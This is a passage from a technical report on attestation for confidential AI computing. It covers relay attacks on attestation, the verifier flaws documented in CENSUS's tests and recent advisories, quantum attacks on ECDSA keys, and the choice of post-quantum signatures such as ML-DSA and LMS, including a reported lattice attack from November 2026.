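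One vulnerable draft was withdrawn in July 2026, and the software company Privasys moved two of its programs to post-handshake attestation in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

### What ties this GPU to this CPU?

A similar problem arises between the chips in a server, because only the software in the virtual machine links the GPU to the CPU. Chuang and colleagues could therefore use a GPU report from another computer.

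CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) shows how to build that link in practice. CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tested early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and H100 GPUs. Intel's service for checking both chips at once didn't work there because of compatibility problems, so the testers joined the checks by hand:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the virtual machine.
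2. The program creates a key pair and a certificate, then gets a CPU report containing the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the report, the measurements and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server presents the same certificate.
5. The program picks a second nonce, has NVIDIA's service check the GPU, and returns the signed token over that connection.
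6. The client checks the token and sends its workload over the same connection.

The certificate links the two checks, so the method fails if its private key leaks. The client also relies on the program to choose a fresh nonce for the GPU and to query the GPU that will do the work. A dishonest program could fetch a token from a GPU in another building. The client can rule this out only if the CPU's measurements cover the program.

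Attestation also needs to cover the GPU driver. CENSUS found that the GPU's signed measurements include the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could therefore interfere with the SPDM session while the GPU's report remained correct.

By June 2026, Intel offered the combined check for H100 and B200 GPUs, on customers' own hardware and on certain clouds. Its documentation doesn't specify whether Google's cloud is included. The link still depends on measured software, and the service allows the GPU to be on a remote server. The hospital may not mind if a genuine GPU is in another building, as long as the data stays encrypted on the way, but an inspector who wants to know which GPUs are in this building could be badly misled.

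CENSUS also tried to reproduce the measurements in the CPU's report. The testers rebuilt the Intel enclave that signs TDX reports and got the published hash. They couldn't do the same for Intel's TDX module, the trusted firmware that isolates virtual machines, because Intel offered no way to reproduce the module's measurement. Google let customers verify its boot firmware but didn't publish the source code. For both the TDX module and the boot firmware, a matching hash shows that the vendor's software is running, but the customer has to trust the vendor about what that software does.

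### Mistakes by the verifier

Even a report tied to the right machine helps only if the verifier checks it properly. For example, a chip with old, vulnerable firmware can produce an accurate report that includes the version number, so the verifier has to set a minimum version and raise it after each security fix. Operators may resist because updates can break things. When CENSUS installed version 565 of NVIDIA's driver instead of the recommended 550, the virtual machine's operating system crashed.

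Revocation checks are also easy to neglect. NVIDIA's GPU certificates effectively never expire, so a verifier that skips the check would accept a stolen GPU key indefinitely. An attacker might also block the revocation service or replay an old answer, so NVIDIA's token has separate fields for whether the service's response was valid, whether its nonce matched and whether the certificate was still good. An attacker who blocks the service can still get past a verifier that treats a missing response as approval.

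Other mistakes are in the policy, the list of rules that a report must satisfy. Cocos AI turns off its programming language's standard certificate check and relies on its own code, and Miladinovic and colleagues warn that any bug there could leave a connection completely unverified. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two advisories with severity scores of 9.1, higher than for the relay attack. In the first, the verifier could accept a report from an AMD machine even if its report data field, which links the report to the nonce and the public key, was empty or missing. In the second, the verifier could match a report from an Intel machine to the wrong session.

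Contrast had a different problem that month. Its generated policies didn't detect every substitution of a container image, so a machine could pass attestation with the wrong program. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) records a critical flaw from October in Privasys's virtual machine software, including its builds for TDX with GPUs. The software didn't validate the origin of something it received.

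OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) recommends policies that check every available field, including firmware versions. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, has a particularly strict policy. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build in a transparency log, and users' devices communicate only with machines whose measurements match the log.

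### Relying on the vendor's answer

A customer can avoid much of this work by sending the report to Intel or NVIDIA and accepting the signed token that comes back. But Intel's token lists the policies a machine failed as well as the ones it met, so a program that checks only the signature might accept a machine that failed every one. When the token covers several GPUs, it has a single field with their overall result, which Intel recommends checking first. That field covers only the GPUs, so the customer still has to check the CPU's measurements.

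The customer should also compare the token with the original report. CENSUS warns that a customer who skips this step is trusting Intel's online service instead of the hardware. The testers found a bug in the service that showed this danger was real. They considered it an honest mistake and reported it to Intel.

Customers can instead download Intel's certificates and revocation lists and check the report themselves, which takes more effort but means they don't have to trust the verification service. They still have to trust Intel because, according to CENSUS, it can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key. Intel could therefore sign an altered report that passes every check, though CENSUS thinks this is unlikely. A hospital can probably accept that risk, but a government that distrusts the United States might not.

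### Lists of known machines

Better protocols and stricter policies would stop B from borrowing A's report, but they wouldn't expose C, the genuine machine in the garage. To detect C, the hospital needs a location check or a list of approved processors, like those some blockchain projects adopted after TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues cite Proof of Cloud as a source on these measures.

A list works because each processor has a lasting identity, such as the chip ID in AMD's reports. Someone confirms that a chip is in a guarded data centre and adds its ID to a signed list. The hospital then accepts a report only if it comes from a chip on the list, so it rejects any report from C, however good the report is.

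OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that older versions of Contrast accepted any valid report with the expected firmware and software, whichever machine had produced it. An attacker who had compromised one TEE machine anywhere and could intercept the customer's traffic could use that machine to impersonate a Contrast server.

SEAT participants have asked how a customer would get the list of legitimate chip IDs. If the cloud company supplies it, the customer is again trusting the company that attestation was meant to check. An independent organisation could visit the data centres and compile the list, but customers would have to trust its inspectors and its signing key. It would also need to notice when somebody sold or moved a server. A fixed ID also reduces privacy somewhat, because anyone who sees several reports can recognise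 the same machine. Intel encrypts its processors' platform IDs partly to prevent this.

A list is useful to a hospital that trusts its cloud company's buildings but not every TEE owner in the world. It helps an inspector much less, because the company under inspection may own both A and B, and both may be on the list.

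## What would a quantum computer do to attestation, and when must signatures change?

Better protocols and lists of approved chips depend on nobody being able to work out a private key from its public key. A large quantum computer could do that without touching the chip. No existing machine comes close, but chips stay in service for years, and an inspector may need their records for even longer.

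### From the public key to the private key

Most attestation relies on ECDSA, whose keys come from an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get a third. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of a publicly known point G. The multiples of G repeat after every n additions, so arithmetic on the multipliers is modulo n. Computing Q from d is quick, but computing d from Q on a 256-bit curve would take an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is infeasible.

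In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found a shortcut for quantum computers. It uses the function

f(a, b) = aG + bQ = (a + bd)G.

If b goes up by 1 and a goes down by d, the result stays the same. The function therefore repeats, and the amount a drops at each step, d, is the private key. Suppose n = 13 and d = 5. The pairs (2, 0), (10, 1), (5, 2) and (0, 3) all give the point 2G. From each pair to the next, a falls by 5, wrapping from 0 to 12.

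An ordinary computer has to try pairs until two results match. Shor's algorithm finds the step more directly:

1. The quantum computer prepares a superposition, a single state that combines every pair (a, b).
2. It computes f on the whole combination, which is nearly all of the work.
3. It measures the result. This gives one random point and leaves only the pairs that lead to it, which are evenly spaced.
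4. It applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes most outcomes cancel out. The ones that remain are pairs of numbers (u, v) with v = ud mod n.
5. An ordinary computer calculates d = vu⁻¹ mod n.

In the toy case, the machine might return u = 4 and v = 7. The inverse of 4 modulo 13 is 10, and 7 × 10 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 13. A related algorithm by Shor breaks RSA, the other widely used signature scheme.

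Hash functions have no such repeating pattern to exploit. The main quantum threat to them is Grover's algorithm, which speeds up guessing. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) explains that the algorithm halves a hash's strength in bits against a search for an input with a given hash. For SHA-384, which NVIDIA uses for measurements in its network devices, the work falls from 2³⁸⁴ guesses to 2¹⁹², which is still far out of reach. Finding any two files with the same hash already takes about 2¹⁹² steps on ordinary computers, and the best known quantum attack is not much better. So a long enough hash should still identify M's weights in 2040, even if the signature on the report can no longer be trusted by then.

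### How big a machine would it take?

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which make frequent errors. Engineers plan to combine hundreds of physical qubits into each logical qubit, which is reliable enough for a long calculation. The length of the calculation depends mostly on how many Toffoli gates it uses, because these basic operations are slow.

Estimates of both have fallen quickly. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) quotes an earlier estimate of 2,330 logical qubits and 126 billion Toffoli gates for P-256, a standard 256-bit curve. *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (2025) estimated about 4,300 logical qubits on hardware where qubits interact only with their neighbours on a flat grid.

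In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a team led from Google (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) then reduced the requirements to 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could do this in 18 to 23 minutes. Much of the calculation doesn't depend on the public key, so a machine that does that part in advance would need only 9 to 12 minutes once the key is known. To avoid helping attackers, the team withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof that they have them.

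Their figures are for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. NVIDIA's attestation uses P-384, for which they give only a rule of about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key, or roughly 1,700 in total. If the number of gates grows with the cube of the key length, as it does in standard methods, an attack would take a little over an hour. The longer key makes an attack 2⁶⁴ times harder for ordinary computers, but it might delay attackers with a quantum computer by one hardware generation at most.

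Other designs trade size for speed. IonQ, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers, modelled a 20,000-qubit attack on a 256-bit curve that would take just under 26 days. Thompson (2026), in *Could 30,000 Qubits Put Exposed Bitcoin Keys at Risk?*, reports an estimate that an attack with about 30,000 specialised qubits would take roughly an hour. Khattar, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum attacks on elliptic curve cryptography*, calculate that a fleet of 13 machines joined by a quantum network, or 37 joined by an ordinary one, could split the work and recover a key about 21 seconds after receiving the public key. The fleet could then attack further keys without repeating the preparation.

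Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 physical qubits, and the Babbush design would need nearly 5,000 times as many. Alvy (2026), in *Avances en el descifrado con hardware público de claves de criptografía*, reported in April that publicly available quantum computers had broken only toy elliptic-curve keys. Estimates of the number of qubits needed may also be too low. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that a well-known estimate of a million qubits for breaking RSA assumes that none of them is defective.

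But estimates of the quantum computer needed for the attack keep falling. In October, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reported on a circuit that does the central step of the attack with 893 qubits and no more gates than Google's. Nobody knows when a capable machine will exist, and the falling estimates are a good reason not to plan around a late date.

### What each broken key allows

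Attestation uses several keys, and what a forger can do with a recovered key depends on which one it is. The table covers the case where all of them use elliptic curves or RSA.

| Key | What the forger can do | What might limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Write any report in one chip's name, with any nonce | Revoking that key's certificate |
| Device identity key | Certify new attestation keys for false machines that all claim to be that chip | Revoking the chip, once somebody notices |
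| Manufacturer's root key | Issue certificates for chips that never existed | A separate list of real chips' public keys, though the forger could attack those too |
| Key that signs reference values | Make a verifier expect the hash of false firmware | A copy of the true values saved earlier |
| Firmware-signing key | Make real chips run false firmware | A hash taken by fixed code before the firmware starts |
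| Session key exchange | Decrypt recorded traffic, or alter traffic in a session that is still open | Short sessions |

The first quantum computers will probably be scarce, so their owners would probably target a manufacturer's root key first. Recovering that key affects every chip the manufacturer has ever certified, rather than the single chip affected by recovering an attestation key.

A broken key exchange mostly threatens secrecy, because someone who decrypts old traffic can't change what the GPU did at the time. But an attacker who breaks the exchange while the session is still open could also tamper with the traffic. The driver and an H100 derive all their session keys from one shared secret, and a server may run for weeks. If an elliptic-curve exchange produced that secret and the two sides never renew it, an attacker who recovered it in an hour could alter commands and data on their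 way to the GPU for the rest of those weeks.

### Why a forged firmware signature is the worst case

Suppose a manufacturer moves its attestation keys, certificates and root to post-quantum signatures, which quantum computers aren't expected to break, but the chip's boot code, fixed at the factory, still checks firmware signatures with an elliptic-curve public key. The cloud company could use a quantum computer to recover the matching private key, then write, sign and install its own firmware.

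The boot code accepts the signature. If the false firmware includes the part that takes measurements and uses the attestation key, it can put f1a0, the hash of the genuine firmware, into every report. It can also report 7c3e while the chip runs a cheaper model. The chip then signs the report with its real post-quantum key, and the hospital finds nothing wrong. Checking a list of approved chips or inspecting the data centre wouldn't expose the false firmware, because the chip is on the list and in the right rack.

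A forger with this key controls a real chip and can also turn off its isolation, whereas the other keys only let a forger make false statements about a chip.

DICE can provide a second defence if fixed code measures the firmware, as in Caliptra, because forged firmware then gets a different key from the genuine version. A verifier will detect the forgery only if it checks the firmware hash in the certificates. The certificates also need post-quantum signatures. Without them, a forger with a quantum computer can recover the key of the layer below and issue a certificate containing the genuine firmware's hash, f1a0.

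The firmware key is also the hardest to replace. A manufacturer can issue new certificates remotely, but it can't change a public key in read-only memory. If the key can be replaced, the update has to arrive before the old key is broken, because after that the chip would also accept forged updates. D'Onghia and Lioy therefore recommend hash-based signatures for secure boot. These rely only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer than the mathematics behind newer schemes.

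### Live checks and old records

Babbush and colleagues distinguish attacks on a Bitcoin payment in progress, where the attacker has minutes to recover the key, from attacks on keys that have been public for a long time. Attestation has targets for both kinds of attack.

A quantum computer that takes 26 days to recover a key could still defeat a live check, in which the hospital sends a nonce and expects an answer within seconds. The nonce limits only the time for signing. Every report comes with the chip's certificates, so a forger could have recovered the device identity key months earlier. With that key, a laptop can sign a fresh nonce in milliseconds.

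The speed of an attack matters when keys are new for each connection. Some attested TLS systems create a key pair for every connection, and the two sides also exchange fresh values, gˣ and gʸ. An attacker who recovers x or y while the connection is open can read and alter its traffic, even if the report is genuine and correctly tied to that connection. A fleet that takes 21 seconds to do this could threaten any connection that lasts longer, but IonQ's design would be far too slow.

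If nobody could forge the signature when the hospital checked it live, a quantum computer built later can't make the result of that check wrong. The hospital can also stop accepting ECDSA as soon as the danger looks close.

An archived record offers no such protection to someone who first reads it in 2040. By then, a forger might recover a key from 2026 and use it to backdate a report, just as a thief with a stolen key can. It would be nearly as bad if a company could disown a true but embarrassing record by pointing out that anybody could have made it. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) calls this kind of threat "trust now, exploit later".

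### Protecting a record until 2040

An old record remains useful if someone can prove that it existed before anyone could forge it. To get that proof, the inspector can send a hash of the record to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the date. But many of these services sign with RSA or elliptic curves, so a forger with a quantum computer could backdate the timestamp too. Either the service has to use a post-quantum signature, or someone has to get a new timestamp covering both the record and the old timestamp before the old scheme fails.

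The inspector can also avoid relying on signatures by putting each day's records into a Merkle tree and publishing the root hash somewhere nobody can quietly change it. In 1995, for example, the company Surety began printing a weekly hash of its customers' documents in the *New York Times*. To insert a record later, a forger would have to find one that matches the published hash, and quantum computers don't help much with that.

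This requires few resources. If 10,000 chips each produce a report every hour, the inspector has 240,000 reports a day. A Merkle tree of that size has 18 levels, so proving that one report is in the tree takes 18 hashes, or 864 bytes with SHA-384. The published hash also reveals nothing about the company's models.

This is how it might work for a chip sold in 2026 if a quantum computer arrives in 2034, a date we assume for the example and do not forecast.

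| Year | What happens | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A company buys the chip, whose keys use P-384 | Signatures are sound |
| 2027 | The inspector sends a nonce, checks the report and saves it with its certificates, reference values and revocation answers. The day's root hash, 5be2, appears in several newspapers and archives | Anyone can later show that the record existed in 2027 |
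| 2031 | The inspector has a post-quantum service timestamp the whole log | The log has a second, independent date |
| 2034 | A quantum computer recovers the chip's identity key | New reports from this chip prove nothing by themselves |
| 2039 | The company forges a report dated 2027 that names a different model | The forgery has a valid signature |
| 2040 | A court receives both reports | Only the genuine one has 18 hashes that lead to 5be2 |

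The inspector has to save the supporting files in 2027 because NVIDIA's services may not be available in 2040. The court also needs a rule that unlogged reports don't count, or the company could claim that its report was left out of the log by accident.

A log proves only the date of a report. If the company forged the report in 2027 with an interposer, the log would preserve the forgery. It also can't show what a chip did during hours when nobody logged a report.

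D'Onghia and Lioy cite a rule of thumb called Mosca's inequality, which shows how much logging helps. Let x be the number of years a signature must stay convincing, y the years needed to replace the scheme, and z the years until a capable quantum computer exists. There is a problem if x + y > z. For records that must last 14 years and a replacement that takes until 2031, x + y is 19, so signatures from the old scheme are safe only if no such computer arrives before 2045. If logging is prompt, x falls to about a day, so the replacement only has to be finished before the computer arrives.

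### The deadlines

The firmest deadlines come from the US government and apply to its own systems. In June 2026, President Trump signed two orders on quantum technology (Kelley, 2026, *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*). One of them, Executive Order 14412, covers the move to post-quantum cryptography. Agencies must move their high-value assets and high-impact systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and finish everything else by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The White House budget office then told agencies to migrate in phases and submit plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*).

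Otto (2026) instead says in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the order moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. The account with separate dates is probably right, because it fits the timetable the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in October.

That timetable is in NIST's report IR 8547, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026). According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), it deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, so P-384 gets no more time than P-256. People may still use a deprecated algorithm, but they accept some risk. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will disallow these algorithms after 2035. NIST (2026) says the timelines are for federal agencies, and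 are a resource for technology providers and others planning their own move.

National security systems, which include classified and military networks, have an earlier deadline. They follow the NSA's list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0. Otto writes that new purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The NSA's October announcement requires only that new commercial systems be "capable of supporting" them. The difference matters for chips because a GPU might support a post-quantum signature in its software while its boot code still relies on an elliptic curve. Older systems that can't support the new algorithms are due to be retired by 2030.

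None of these rules requires a private cloud company to change the chips it uses for a hospital. The rules may still affect that company indirectly, because manufacturers that want to sell to the US government have to build compliant hardware and probably won't make a separate version for everyone else. Some companies are acting voluntarily, and Otto notes that Google has set a target of 2029.

A chip sold in 2026 could easily still be working in 2031, and its boot code can't be changed after it leaves the factory. Manufacturers therefore need to build post-quantum firmware checks into the chips they are designing now. Report signatures can change somewhat later if the hardware allows them to be updated, and logging can begin before either change.

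### What the agencies said in December

On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up the transition. It asked them to start with firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because owners may be unable to change either on devices they have already bought. It also asked them to plan to replace hardware where necessary. The table of keys leads to the same order of priority.

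The advice also gave a new reason for urgency, which was that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices added in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

The agencies didn't name the affected systems or the companies. Days earlier, Anthropic had published an attack that weakens confidence in lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum signature standard. Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the agencies meant that work. The NSA referred to companies in the plural and did not change its lattice-based standards.

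The accompanying guidance tells operators to remove several unapproved algorithms, including some widely used to secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. National security systems were never supposed to use these algorithms, and the guidance doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened them. It also suggests that larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, could serve as a stopgap where an upgrade isn't yet possible.

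So the December statements give a verifier no specific reason to reject an ECDSA attestation report today, but they don't rule out a weakness that ordinary computers could exploit. If there is one, the arrival of a quantum computer would no longer be the relevant deadline, and only records already logged would be safe from it.

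## Which post-quantum signatures suit attestation, and how secure are they?

Chip makers replacing ECDSA can choose between two families of signatures that NIST has approved. ML-DSA (FIPS 204) relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA (FIPS 205), LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions. ML-DSA is more convenient for a chip that signs often, but in November 2026 Anthropic published an attack on the kind of lattice it uses. Hash-based signatures rest on safer assumptions, but SLH-DSA signatures are very large, and LMS and XMSS require the signer to keep an exact count of the signatures it has made.

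### How ML-DSA signs a message

A toy version of ML-DSA with small numbers is easier to follow. Here, we do all arithmetic modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97.

The signer picks two small secrets, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, and a public number, A = 38. It then computes

t = As₁ + s₂ = 38 × 2 − 1 = 75.

The public key is A and t. If s₂ were zero, anyone could divide t by A to get s₁. In the full-size scheme, the small error s₂ prevents this, and recovering the secrets amounts to finding an unusually short vector in a lattice. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors (LWE).

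To sign a message, the signer does the following:

1. It commits to a random mask y between −20 and 20, say 11. It computes w = Ay = 418, which is 30 modulo 97, and rounds w to the nearest ten, which is also 30.
2. It hashes the message together with the rounded w. The hash determines the challenge c, a small number, say 1.
3. It computes the response z = y + cs₁ = 11 + 2 = 13.
4. If z is above 18 or below −18, it discards the attempt and starts again with a new mask. Otherwise, c and z are the signature.

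The verifier doesn't know y, s₁ or s₂, but can compute

Az − ct = A(y + cs₁) − c(As₁ + s₂) = w − cs₂.

Here that gives 31, which also rounds to 30. The verifier hashes the message with 30, gets c = 1, and accepts. (The signer also rejects attempts where the error might push w across a rounding boundary.) A forger who could choose c first could pick any small z and calculate a matching w, but c comes from hashing w, so the forger would need to know the hash before choosing its input.

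Step 4 protects the key. If the signer published z = 22 with c = 1, anyone could tell that s₁ is at least 2, because the mask is never above 20. Less extreme responses outside the range −18 to 18 would also leak a little, and the leaks would add up over many signatures. Within that range, every response is equally likely whatever the secret is, so z reveals nothing about it.

The real scheme replaces each of these numbers with a polynomial with 256 coefficients, modulo 8,380,417. In ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, A is a four-by-four grid of polynomials, and s₁ and s₂ are lists of four polynomials with coefficients from −2 to 2. The mask's coefficients go up to 131,072 and the secret can shift them by at most 78, so the signer rejects any response with a coefficient of 130,994 or more.

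*WEPWAWET-CORE* (El-Hadedy and Hwu, 2026) describes an ML-DSA-44 signer for spacecraft, built on a programmable chip. The expected average under the standard is 4.25 attempts per signature, and the signer averaged 4.49 over 4,234 signatures. Software on the same board's small processor cores typically took 0.89 milliseconds to sign, though signatures that need many attempts take several times longer. Even those are fast compared with the 98 milliseconds Jin and colleagues needed to produce a report on Amazon's cloud.

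Anyone who learns ML-DSA's mask y can subtract it from z and work out s₁, just as anyone who learns k can work out an ECDSA key. Switching to ML-DSA doesn't fix the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited, so ML-DSA software that handles y carelessly could leak its key the same way. El-Hadedy and Hwu therefore generate the mask and store the key in a part of the chip that the main processor can't read.

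### Signatures made of hashes

Signing a single digit from 0 to 15 shows how a hash-based signature works. The signer picks a random secret x, hashes it 15 times in a row, and publishes the final value. To sign the digit 6, the signer reveals the value after six hashes. The verifier hashes that value nine more times and checks that the result matches the published value.

Nobody can turn this signature into one for 5, because that would require running a hash backwards, but anyone can hash once more to get a signature for 7. To prevent this, the signer adds a checksum that goes down whenever a digit goes up, so a forger who raises a digit has to run one of the checksum's chains backwards. A SHA-256 hash has 64 such digits and the checksum has three, so signing a message takes 67 chains, and the revealed values occupy 2,144 bytes.

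Each set of chains is safe for only one message. If the signer signs a 6 and later a 2 with the same chain, an attacker can produce any digit from 2 upwards. NIST's standard for these schemes, SP 800-208, warns that two signatures from one such key can make forgery feasible.

A Merkle tree combines many one-time keys under a single public key. The signer builds the tree over, say, 1,024 one-time keys and publishes the root as the public key. Each signature includes the number of the one-time key, the 67 revealed values and the ten hashes that connect the key to the root. LMS and XMSS both work this way. XMSS mixes extra values into its hashes so that its security proof can assume less about the hash function, while LMS is simpler and faster.

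The signer must never use the same one-time key twice, so it has to keep count of the keys it has used. If the power fails after the chip signs but before it saves the new count, the chip will reuse a key when it restarts. Restoring a backup or copying the key to a second machine has the same effect. The cloud company controls the power, so it could also cause reuse on purpose. If the chip keeps its count in outside memory, a device like DDRop, which makes a failed write look successful to the processor, might cause reuse without a power cut.

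A well-designed chip saves the new count before releasing the signature, so if it fails between the two steps, that key is never used. The chip needs storage that can't be rolled back, and it can also run out of keys. Signing a report every hour for five years takes 43,800 keys, and signing every minute takes about 2.6 million.

SLH-DSA does not require the signer to keep count of used keys. It stacks several layers of trees, in which the keys in each tree sign the roots of the trees below, with around 2⁶⁴ keys at the bottom. The signer picks one of these bottom keys at random for each message, so it will hardly ever pick the same one twice. To tolerate an occasional repeat, the bottom keys use a "few-time" scheme called FORS, in which the message's hash selects one secret from each of several small trees. Reusing a FORS key once or twice only slightly weakens it. Keys in the higher trees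 can be reused safely because the signer derives all the trees from one seed, so each key always signs the same root.

SLH-DSA's disadvantages are large signatures and slow signing. The smallest signature is 7,856 bytes and takes roughly two million hashes to create. Each security level has an "s" version with smaller signatures and an "f" version that signs faster.

### Sizes and security levels

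NIST grades the security of post-quantum schemes from level 1 to level 5. Breaking a scheme at level 1, 3 or 5 should be at least as hard as guessing a 128-, 192- or 256-bit key for AES, the most widely used cipher. Breaking one at level 2 should be at least as hard as finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The table gives sizes in bytes. Its figures for LMS and XMSS assume 1,024 one-time keys each and the chains described above.

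| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | About 2¹⁹² steps for an ordinary computer, but a large quantum computer breaks it |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 2 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 3 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 5 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-192s | 48 | 16,224 | 3 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 5 |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 64 | 49,856 | 5 |
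| LMS (SHA-256) | 56 | 2,508 | None assigned; relies on 256-bit hashes |
| XMSS (SHA-256) | 68 | 2,500 | None assigned; relies on 256-bit hashes |
| FN-DSA-512 | 897 | 666 | 1 |
| FN-DSA-1024 | 1,793 | 1,280 | 5 |

FN-DSA is a second lattice scheme, and the sizes given are for Falcon, the design behind it. FN-DSA's small signatures would be useful in certificates, but signing uses floating-point arithmetic that is hard to program without leaking the key through timing. NIST hadn't finished the standard, numbered FIPS 206, by the end of November 2026, so a chip designer can't yet rely on it.

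Large signatures cause the most trouble in protocols that expect short messages. For example, Ivezic (2026), in *Cloudflare Adds Post-Quantum DNSSEC to 1.1.1.1 Resolver*, reports that even ML-DSA-44's 2,420-byte signatures break assumptions in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses.

### Which scheme for which key?

Hash-based signatures suit the firmware key best. The manufacturer might sign a few dozen releases a year, all in one secure facility, so it can track which one-time keys it has used and won't run out. The chip only has to verify signatures, which takes about 500 hashes for LMS, and it already needs a hash function for its measurements. The public key takes up 56 bytes of read-only memory, and even a 30-kilobyte signature is small next to the firmware. If the manufacturer doesn't trust itself to track used keys for 20 years, it can use SLH-DSA, which doesn't require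 tracking.

The same reasoning applies to the manufacturer's root key, which signs only a few certificates but has to last for decades. A factory that issues certificates for millions of individual chips, however, would exhaust an LMS tree with a million keys, so it would need either stacked trees, SLH-DSA, or ML-DSA.

ML-DSA is the natural choice for keys that the chip itself uses, because it can sign any number of reports without keeping count. With LMS, the chip must track which one-time keys it has used. Under DICE, the chip derives its keys again at every start, and the same firmware always gets the same key. If that were an LMS key and the count went back to zero at each restart, the chip would immediately reuse one-time keys. It would also have to compute about a million hashes to rebuild a tree of 1,024 keys.

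The switch makes the evidence much larger. To check an H100's report, a verifier needs the signature on the report and four certificates, since it has its own copy of the root. The keys and signatures total 864 bytes with P-384 throughout and 33,503 bytes with ML-DSA-87. If the root key uses SLH-DSA-256s and everything below it uses ML-DSA-87, the total is 58,668 bytes. Even that is trivial for a hospital that opens one connection. An inspector who archives 240,000 reports a day would store about 1.1 gigabytes of ML-DSA-87 signatures daily, plus the certificates once, which is manageable even without combining signatures.

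### The attack of November 2026

Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November 2026. Its researchers had used unreleased Claude models to produce them and had shared drafts two weeks earlier with the US government and outside cryptographers. Some of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a 21-member panel from universities and industry that published an assessment on the same day as the papers.

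The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for module lattices, the structured lattices that ML-DSA uses. ML-DSA's polynomials follow the rule X²⁵⁶ = −1, so multiplying by X moves every coefficient up one place, and the last one returns to the start with its sign flipped. This structure makes keys smaller and arithmetic faster, but it also means that every short vector in the lattice comes with shifted copies of itself. Cryptographers have long worried that an attacker could exploit such regularities, which unstructured lattices lack.

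CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out minor factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n).

Here n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, k is the rank (roughly, how many polynomials make up the secret), and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, the attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. If poly(k) were 1 and the logarithm were base two, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps for n = 256 and 2¹⁰⁰ for n = 1,024. An exponential attack that also took 2⁶⁴ steps for n = 256 would take 2²⁵⁶ for n = 1,024.

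So the result is a big theoretical advance against schemes that make lattices harder by raising n. But all three versions of ML-DSA use n = 256, and the stronger ones use more polynomials. ML-DSA-44 has a four-by-four grid of them, and ML-DSA-87 has an eight-by-seven grid. Using more polynomials makes the attack much harder because the rank k is in the exponent. If poly(k) were k², going from k = 1 to k = 4 would raise the attacker's work from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰²⁴ operations.

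That example is invented, but the real attack is at least as impractical. CIRG's members used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it needs, and concluded that breaking ML-DSA-44 would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes the number as at least a 302-digit figure, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ written out. By comparison, ML-DSA-44 is designed to be about as hard to break by known methods as finding a SHA-256 collision, which takes about 2¹²⁸ hashes. The Google-led design for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve needs 90 million slow operations, or about 2²⁶.

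FN-DSA looks more exposed if the attack improves. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the standardised lattice schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, all much smaller than the attack requires. FN-DSA uses the larger two. It gets its extra security by doubling the degree, n, while keeping the rank small, and Anthropic's algorithm scales well when n grows and the rank stays small.

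### How worried are the experts?

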